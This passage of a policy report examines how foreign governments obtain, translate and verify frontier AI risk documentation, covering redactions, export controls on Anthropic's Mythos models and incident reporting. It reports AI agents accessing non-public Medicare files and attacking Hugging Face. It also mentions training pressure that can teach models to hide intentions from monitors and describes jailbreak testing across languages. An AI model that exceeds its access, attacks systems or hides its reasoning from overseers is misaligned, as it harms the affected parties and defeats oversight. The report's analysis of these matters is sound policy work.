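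The summary was stronger than the answers it was based on, although none of this involved a redaction. Only someone who could question the company was likely to discover how much stronger it was. METR also wrote that it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

Developers still have a good case for withholding short, dangerous facts, such as a way to bypass a filter. They have a much weaker case for withholding the survey's wording, the number of people who changed their answers, or the share of a scan that failed. Publishing these would mostly cause the developer some embarrassment, and it would help foreign readers more than publishing a dangerous detail would, because they could better judge how far to trust the result.

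### Stated reasons and independent readers

Requiring a reason for each cut takes little effort and shows readers where the gaps are. But Anthropic's labels for Opus 4.6 were only a few words long, and a reviewer needed the full text to notice that two of them were imprecise. A more useful explanation would also state whether the missing passage supports or weakens the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement of this sort, assuring readers that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

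Review by independent readers has been a more effective check than labels. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions from anyone who monitors that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Access to the full text would not have led to this correction if METR had not also had the right to ask questions.

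However, the reviewer depends on the company. Anthropic checked METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and of the February report's research section before publication, and could have blocked either review entirely. METR wants future checks to cover only redactions. For the report on four companies, METR had already removed the companies' right to approve publication, but each could quietly withdraw before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve good relations, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

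A foreign government has no say in who the reviewer is or what the reviewer examines. The government might trust the process more if it could nominate a biologist to a review team whose members had agreed to keep the details secret. Starting in 2028, Illinois will give independent auditors access to unredacted documents, but they will check whether developers comply with the law, which may not answer the questions of a foreign government such as Kenya's.

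Sharing documentation with more readers gives thieves more targets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A reviewer that held unredacted weapons findings from several developers would attract more capable attackers.

### Reading rooms and minimum contents

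In a secure reading room, a Kenyan official could read the full text under supervision, without taking copies. This would suit a long technical argument or a trade secret that is hard to reproduce from memory, but would work badly for the name of a pathogen, which is easy to remember. States with weapons programmes would ask for access too, and the developer or its government would have to decide whom to admit. Passages covered by national security law would probably remain closed. An official who needed a virologist's advice might also learn little from reading 186 pages alone in an afternoon.

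A list of contents that developers may never cut would help more governments, because it would not depend on an invitation. For catastrophic risks, it could require the published version to state:

- which capability thresholds the model has reached, with the exact wording of each threshold;
- which safeguards the conclusion depends on, and how long and how widely any of them failed;
- who tested the model, and whether any evaluator disagreed with the conclusion;
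- whether unpublished evidence weakens the conclusion.

The wording of a threshold matters because it can change while the name stays the same, as happened with Anthropic's upper weapons threshold. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out every other way it might help. A reader told only that the model was below the threshold would not know that the definition had changed.

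The EU Code comes closest to such a list because any published summary must describe the results and safeguards, but it often lets the developer publish no summary. SB 53 requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results but lets developers redact them. A legislature could fix this by prohibiting the redaction of a few specific sentences. Anthropic's account of its filter gap suggests that publishing those sentences need not be dangerous.

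Developers might respond by writing vaguer conclusions or publishing only the minimum. An independent reader would still have to check that the sentences were true. A domestic law also couldn't guarantee foreigners access to them if the home government could classify the finding itself. For Kenya, the most valuable item would be the statement about unpublished evidence, since the ministry could use it to decide when to ask for more and when not to rely on the word "low".

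## Languages in which the documents can be read

English is an official language of Kenya, so the health ministry in Nairobi can read a system card on the day it comes out. Mozambique's government works in Portuguese, so a health official in Maputo who doesn't read English well will need a translation, probably a machine translation.

### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic write their risk documentation in English. OpenAI does translate its marketing, as it did for the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

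| Document | Date | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, launch page for GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | English and at least Arabic, Filipino, Hindi, Japanese, Lithuanian, Malayalam and Thai |
| OpenAI, safety overview for GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | English |
| OpenAI, system card for GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | English |
| Anthropic, system cards for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | July to September 2026 | English |

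French or Japanese versions of the safety overview may exist, but they are not easy to find. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the world's most intelligent and the most in line with human intentions. In the English system card, OpenAI reports that Astra's "monitorability", meaning how easily overseers can detect misbehaviour by watching the model work, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

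Developers outside the English-speaking world have published little risk documentation in other languages. METR's December 2025 count included no published safety framework from France's Mistral or any Chinese developer. DeepSeek wrote the technical paper on its R1 model in English.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has equal legal force in 24 languages, but the Code of Practice is official only in English. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts AI-generated translations of the Code and asks readers to report errors, according to the notice on its *Safety & Security Chapter*. A reader in Lisbon can therefore cite the Act's Article 55 in Portuguese, but has only an unofficial translation of the Code's rules on Model Reports.

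For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU AI Act lets a national authority demand documentation in an EU language it can easily understand. Articles 53 and 55, which cover general-purpose AI models, don't specify a language. The EU's general language rules let a company in a member state write to EU institutions in any official language, so Anthropic Ireland can file in English. This is unlikely to be a problem for the AI Office, but a national authority that later receives the same file may have to translate it.

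In South Korea, the domestic representative would have to deal with the question of language. The ministry works in Korean and would probably expect at least a summary in Korean.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report to list "the languages supported" by the model (ZwillGen, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation*, 2025). A developer can comply with an English web page stating that its model supports Swahili, without translating the page or saying whether it tested the safeguards in Swahili.

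### A sentence in Portuguese

In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote of alignment risks that "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". A faithful Portuguese translation would be "Quanto aos riscos de alinhamento, avaliamos agora o risco de danos catastróficos como baixo, em vez de muito baixo."

An official in Maputo could misread the Portuguese translation even though every word in it is defensible. She may know "alinhamento" from wheel alignment or from the Non-Aligned Movement, to which Mozambique belongs. She might then take "riscos de alinhamento" (alignment risks) to mean that alignment is the danger, when Anthropic means the danger of a model that lacks it. "Danos" covers both harm to people and damage to property.

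The rating is the part most easily distorted in translation. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in July's card to "low" in September's, although "low" sounds reassuring in either language. Another translator might render "low" as "reduzido", which is correct Portuguese but can also mean "reduced". If the official had read "muito baixo" in July's card and "reduzido" in September's, she could conclude that the risk had fallen. This could happen even if every sentence was translated correctly, because the two documents were translated without a shared glossary.

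Anthropic's rating doesn't include a number, and adding one would make it safer to translate. The UN's climate panel, for example, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, so readers can check the figure whatever word the translator picks.

Some threshold labels are harder to translate than others. Anthropic's "CB-1" looks the same in every language, though its definition still needs translating. The top level in OpenAI's framework, "Critical", is an ordinary word, and a reader who sees "crítico" on its own may not realise that it ranks above "High". Printing the English label beside the translation would solve this.

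Like German, Russian and Chinese, Portuguese also has a single everyday word for both safety and security, "segurança". In a risk report, safety usually means preventing the model from causing harm, and security means preventing people from stealing or tampering with it. "Medidas de segurança" could mean measures for either. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 to signal a change of emphasis, but both names use "segurança" in Portuguese, so readers will miss the change unless the translator explains it.

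### Mistakes on official pages

A developer's own translations can also be faulty. OpenAI's Thai page for Astra compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, but the Thai text splits the older model's name in two and attributes the 72.6% to "Sol". Another passage on the page is still in English.

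The Japanese page includes a quotation about ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, that refers to the human baseline "set by OpenAI" and to the best model OpenAI has tested so far. But the ARC Prize Foundation built the games and scored Astra on them. Most likely, someone at the foundation wrote "our" and "we", and the translation replaced the pronouns with the wrong organisation's name. A reader would then mistake an outside evaluator's finding for the developer's own. The same error in a system card would obscure who ran the test, which is one of the facts a foreign government most needs.

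OpenAI's translated pages render "aligned" differently in nearly every language. The Hindi page writes the English word in Hindi script, which keeps the term but doesn't explain it. The Lithuanian page uses an everyday word for "coordinated". The Malayalam page uses a verb that also describes deploying troops, then a different word for "alignment" in the next sentence. The Japanese page's phrase about human intentions is the clearest, but it goes further than the English, which doesn't specify whose intentions the model follows.

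None of these pages is a risk document, and no one will be hurt if a Thai reader credits the wrong model with a benchmark score. But OpenAI presumably cared about the pages, which were part of its biggest launch of the year, so a ministry that translates a long system card with free software should expect at least as many errors.

### Who translates in other fields

Under the Espoo Convention, governments assess projects such as power stations for environmental harm across borders. The UN commission UNECE administers the treaty, which does not regulate language. UNECE's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention* advises the countries involved to agree at the start of each case which parts of the documents to translate and for whom, who is responsible for the quality of the translation, who pays, and which language people may reply in. The guidance does not set a price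 or a default payer.

UNECE notes that even minor language difficulties can discourage people from taking part, including between countries with closely related languages. It says at least part of the documentation should be in the affected country's language. When a project could affect several countries with different languages, UNECE accepts that full translation is unrealistic and suggests notifying them in one or more of its official languages (English, French and Russian). Frontier AI could affect every country, so under this approach most countries would be notified in a foreign language.

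Anyone who sells a hazardous chemical in the EU must normally provide its safety data sheet in an official language of the country of sale. The supplier must arrange the translation and initially pay for it. Much of the text needs translating only once, because EU law gives standard warnings a code and an official wording in each language. For example, H350 means "May cause cancer", and suppliers can use the official Lithuanian wording instead of translating the warning themselves.

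An AI equivalent of the duty on chemicals would require developers to agree on the warnings, but each developer now sets its own thresholds and can redefine them. The chemicals duty also applies only when a product is sold, so a similar rule for AI would not help a country where the developer has no customers.

### Whether the safeguards were tested in other languages

If filters were tested only in English and stopped 97 of 100 dangerous requests, an official in Maputo could read a perfect translation of the results and still not know how many the filters would stop in Portuguese or in Makhuwa, Mozambique's most widely spoken indigenous language. Safety research still focuses disproportionately on English, according to *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026).

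*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest official test so far. Singapore's AI safety institute led the work, with partners that included Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards). Human reviewers made the final decision on whether each answer was acceptable.

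On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's.

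In the same exercise, an AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, often because it accepted harmful answers that opened with a warning. Machine translation into Cantonese needed "massive" correction because the software kept switching to Mandarin.

These were older models, and most of the results come from a single run. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller experiment on another older model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The English sample is too small to rule out a low failure rate. A model that failed 4% of the time would still answer all 75 prompts safely about once in twenty tries.

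However, *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in English and Korean on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. On tasks with no local content, 12 of the 14 gave less harmful answers in Korean. The average harmfulness score was about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale, and 7.9 points lower for weapons and explosives.

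This is partly because the testers had refined their jailbreaks on American models. When they asked without jailbreaks, the closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while the five open models complied 6 points more often. Some of the apparent safety also came from a general tendency to refuse Korean requests, since models refused harmless ones more often than harmless English ones, in some cases about twice as often.

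These results cover only Korean and are weak evidence of how the same models would behave in Portuguese or Makhuwa. Readers of a system card therefore need to know which languages the developer tested. This matters in English-speaking countries too, because an attacker in Ohio can translate a request into Yoruba and translate the answer back. A list of the languages tested, with an overall result, would help that attacker much less than a list of the languages with weak results.

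### A full translation or a short summary

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has 244 pages, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). At 400 words a page, that is nearly 100,000 words. A human translator working at 2,500 words a day would need about eight weeks, and at 15 cents a word would charge roughly $15,000. On these rough assumptions, a large developer could translate a card into the five official UN languages other than English for about $75,000, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle.

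The delay caused by translation is more serious. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about two months after Opus 5, so a single translator who started on release day would finish just as the next model appeared. Several translators could share the work, but they would be more likely to translate the same term differently.

Developers also revise the English text after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's system card on September 22 and again on September 29. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected a commitment in the Opus 4.6 card from "all future models" to "all future frontier models" above a certain capability. A translation made on release day would have kept the broader commitment unless someone updated it.

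A two-page summary would avoid most of this. A translator could translate it in a day, a specialist could check it, and the developer could release it with the model and correct it when the card changed. It should give each threshold's English label next to its translation, show whether any rating has gone up or down since the last report, and list the languages in which the developer tested its safeguards. OpenAI already translates launch pages that are full of technical claims, so this would be a small addition.

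A company could translate only the favorable findings and leave its reservations in the English original. A legislature could limit this risk by specifying what the summary must contain and treating every language version as the company's own published statement. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would probably already cover a summary on the company's website, but the ban's exception for good-faith statements would protect an honest mistranslation.

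For everything else, the official in Maputo could use machine translation, which should be reliable enough in Portuguese to find the passages worth giving to a human translator, but would serve Makhuwa speakers less well. The institutes that ran the ten-language exercise have native speakers who know the subject, so they would be well placed to write a common glossary, although Portuguese was not one of the ten languages.

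## How a home government controls what other countries receive

Developers make most decisions about redaction and translation, but their home government can overrule them on what leaves the country. The American government did so in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It restricted the models but not the published documents, so for months most other governments could read about Mythos but not test it.

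### A release to a few companies

Anthropic unveiled the first Mythos model on April 7 but gave it only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It thought a public release would endanger critical infrastructure, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these companies could try the model before attackers had anything similar.

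Anthropic set this limit itself, but the White House soon wanted to influence it. When the company proposed adding about 70 organisations, for roughly 120 in all, the administration objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says the objections concerned security and computing capacity, and attributes the account to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. Meanwhile, the administration was seeking wider access for itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

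Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued on April 21 that all relevant institutions should have access to Mythos, to prevent misuse and avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). A German bank could read what Anthropic had published about the model, which under SB 53 should have included at least a summary of the risk assessment. But it could not use Mythos to look for flaws in its systems, while an American company in the programme could. Anthropic also did not have to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, because it had not put the model on the European market.

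### The Commission's wait

On May 6 the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. The office could not yet compel access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the office had nevertheless concluded from its own analysis that Mythos had significant capabilities.

OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own new model, GPT-5.5. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure. The offer also made OpenAI look more cooperative than its main competitor. The Commission welcomed it on May 11, though its spokesperson could not yet say which EU body would get the model (Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to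 GPT-5.5* (2026)).

Two days later, Semafor relayed reports that three Japanese banks had received access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing does not prove that Washington arranged the access, but if it did, one ministerial visit achieved more for Japan than the Commission's talks with Anthropic had for Europe.

Around June 1, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cites unnamed people for this, who said ENISA would join Project Glasswing as the first EU agency with access. A source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. They had not reached an agreement when the US government intervened.

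### The order of June 12

By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a limited group and put Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, on general sale.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company got no specific details of the security concern behind the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreigners access without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report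 carried by News Times (2026).

The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. According to a single-source report, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

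ENISA could now receive Mythos 5 only if Anthropic obtained a licence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was better placed because it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still knew what it had found. Everyone else could read what Anthropic had published, including its statement disputing the order. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

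### Export rules and access to a model

The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and some kinds of information. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence. It does not have to consult the public first. The department had often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

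Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. To cover foreigners inside the United States, it used the concept of a "deemed export", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as sending it to that person's home country.

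It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the customer receives only answers and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied. Commerce's best counterargument may be that remote access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the regulations generally do not treat the possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

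Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence and legal basis for the controls and the criteria for lifting them (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). A company sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. This made the legal question much less urgent but did not resolve it.

### Whether the same rules reach documents

Published accounts of the June order mention limits on the models but none on risk documentation. Export rules can also cover documents, though, and the legal basis for restricting some documents would be firmer than it was for restricting a chatbot. Hoefer points out that the rules have long covered electronic transmissions of non-public technical data. Under these rules, "technology" means information necessary for purposes such as developing or using a controlled item.

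Unclassified technology is no longer subject to the US Export Administration Regulations once a company has posted it on a public website, under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. People in other countries and the developer's own foreign employees can therefore read a published system card without a licence.

An unpublished Model Report lacks that protection, but that doesn't make all of it controlled technology. A statement that the remaining risk is low would hardly help anyone build anything, and neither would most test scores. A detailed account of the training method, or a test transcript containing working attack code, comes closer to the definition. Export rules could therefore most easily apply to the passages that an expert abroad would most need.

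If Commerce required a licence for such a passage and refused it, the developer could probably leave the passage out of the Model Report under the EU Code's exception for national security laws. The rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another. If AISI received controlled technical data from an American developer, it might need American permission to pass the data to Kenya. AISI could more easily share its own conclusions, provided they did not reproduce the data.

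A developer can avoid these limits by publishing the material, unless it is classified or the government has ordered the company to keep it secret. But publishing a method of bypassing a filter would be reckless.

### From a partial easing to ENISA's tests

The American government eased the order in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American institutions, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get access, and that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

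On the same day, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, links both restrictions to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could misuse such models. The request to OpenAI had much the same effect on most foreign users as the order Anthropic had received.

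Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported on. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations even after the order ended, and ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that Anthropic was working with the American government to widen access.

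ENISA's access became public on September 10, when a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency had Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA had received Astra within about a week of its release. It had waited five months for Mythos after Anthropic first announced it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether its new powers secured the access, and neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing.

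The June order accounts for less than three weeks of those five months. Anthropic's reluctance, the security talks and the informal American objections probably explain much of the rest. Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version by the time ENISA's access was confirmed.

### The request to let American agencies test first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times they saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He could have read Anthropic's long system card for the model,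 which reported mixed findings on weapons, but his staff could not repeat the tests.

Politico reported a broader restriction on September 24. Citing unnamed sources, it said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. No published account describes a legal order behind the request.

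American officials wanted systems in the United States to be secure before partners got the models. "They're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model," an unnamed senior official told Politico, as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The British government answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. In June, the Commission had similarly called powerful new models a shared challenge.

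The American argument makes sense for a model that finds unknown software flaws, since a few weeks' head start lets a government patch its networks. But it is a better argument against a wide release than against sharing with one allied testing body, because such sharing endangers American systems only if that body leaks or misuses what it learns. British hospitals and ministries also run much of the same software as American ones, so if AISI finds a serious flaw and tells the manufacturer, the United States benefits from the patch too.

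The official's remark about "every" new model is also hard to assess, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, though American agencies may already have finished with it. Anthropic had put Opus 5.5 on sale two days before Politico's report, so by then any British official could use the commercial version. AISI stood to lose time with the model before its launch, when a developer can still change the model or its safeguards.

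The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. It is not publicly known whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

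### Checking a developer's findings without the model

Officials who want access often argue that they can't check a developer's claims from documents alone. The dispute over Fable 5 partly supports them. Anthropic and Sacks described the same jailbreak very differently, and a government that had only their statements could not tell who was right. A government that had the details of the technique could have checked Anthropic's claim about other models by running the same task on GPT-5.5. But it would have needed access to Fable 5 to find out what else the jailbreak unlocked in that model, and nobody could use Fable 5 at the time.

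Even governments that can test a model themselves may miss some of its risks. Before Fable 5's launch, AISI, the American government and other testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses). Soon afterwards, another company reported a bypass that alarmed American officials. Anthropic considers the bypass narrow, so it may not contradict the testers' result. Still, that result shows only that the testers found no universal jailbreak in the time they had. Testing a model with its filters on may also miss abilities that an attacker could reach by getting round them.

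Documents are enough for some purposes. The AI Office recognised Mythos as a serious concern without having used it, and a government can start patching its systems on that basis. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already using less advanced models to find and fix flaws. METR asked questions about a report and exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's employee survey that testing the model would not have revealed.

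The claim is therefore right about capability scores and the strength of safeguards, but too strong as a general rule. Officials need the documents to decide what to test, and the model to check whether the most important results hold. During September, AISI had the documents for Mythos 5.1 but not the model. ENISA had a model but, as far as is publicly known, no right to see the evidence behind that model's system card.

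### How easily voluntary access can end

The UK AISI's voluntary agreements give it no legal power to make companies share a model. The US government's testing agreements also began as voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed non-binding memoranda with what was then the US AI Safety Institute, which planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies (Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Two years later, the White House could put British access to models second to its own with only a request to the companies.

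Either the developer or its home government can therefore end such an arrangement. Anthropic kept the Commission waiting in the spring, before any order existed. Commerce shut off two models worldwide in one evening. The White House's request to the companies carried no known penalty, but Anthropic had lost its best models for 18 days that summer and had good reason not to antagonize the government. A foreign testing body may not learn why it has lost access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation about Mythos 5.1, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

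AISI regained its access 17 days after Politico's report, following lobbying by Narayan, but gained no new legal right. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On November 17, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) concluded in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. A British law could require developers that sell in the UK to share their models, but it could not give an American company permission that the US government had refused.

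The United States gained more from the settlement. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which gives American officials an early say over future models. Foreign governments might accept waiting if the American testers then shared their findings. But the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Two unnamed former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

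When the AI Security Institute (AISI) loses access, countries without testers of their own lose out too, because AISI publishes some of its findings. In one of these, it found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests how long a home government's control over access can last. Kenya could download and test such an open-weight model without asking Washington, but attackers could download it on the same day.

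## Telling other countries after an incident

A risk report contains a developer's prediction of how its models will behave, and an incident can show that the prediction was wrong. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after such incidents. A foreign ministry that had relied on the earlier rating needed to hear about the incidents to know that the rating was out of date.

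An incident may also affect a country that had no part in the model's release, or involve a model that has not been released. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was unreleased, so Australia had no contract covering it and no system card describing it, and depended on OpenAI to report what had happened.

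### How long Australia waited

The agent opened the files on June 18 in California, which was early on June 19 in Canberra. In November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew a timeline from them, which supplies all but the last row here:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the event |
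|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirms the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
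| October 6 | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. During those 29 days its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news story. The government received formal notice about a week later. There is no public information on whether Altman knew of the incident at the time.

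Australia caused some of the delay itself. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the officials responsible for national cybersecurity. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that Australia "might not have discovered" the breach on its own, as Information Age paraphrased him in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

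### Who heard first in July

The European Commission heard about the July incidents sooner. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. EU officials told Reuters that OpenAI informed the Commission before the public. OpenAI cannot have told the Commission about its role until at least a week after the attack ended.

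Anthropic also briefed the Commission before publishing its incidents on July 30. The earliest incident dated from April, so the Commission may have learned of it about three months later, though the delay after Anthropic discovered it was probably much shorter. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack. If that review uncovered the incidents, Anthropic published them at most about ten days after finding them. It is less clear when American officials learned of either company's incidents.

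Hugging Face had already gone public, which left OpenAI little reason to keep quiet, while nobody in Australia had noticed anything. That may explain the difference better than EU law does, although the Commission was days away from gaining the power to fine both companies. The notice the Commission received was also incomplete, as the Commission later said.

### The deadlines in law

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both set deadlines for reporting incidents. The Code's deadlines depend on what the model's involvement led to.

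| Rule and type of incident | Deadline for first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
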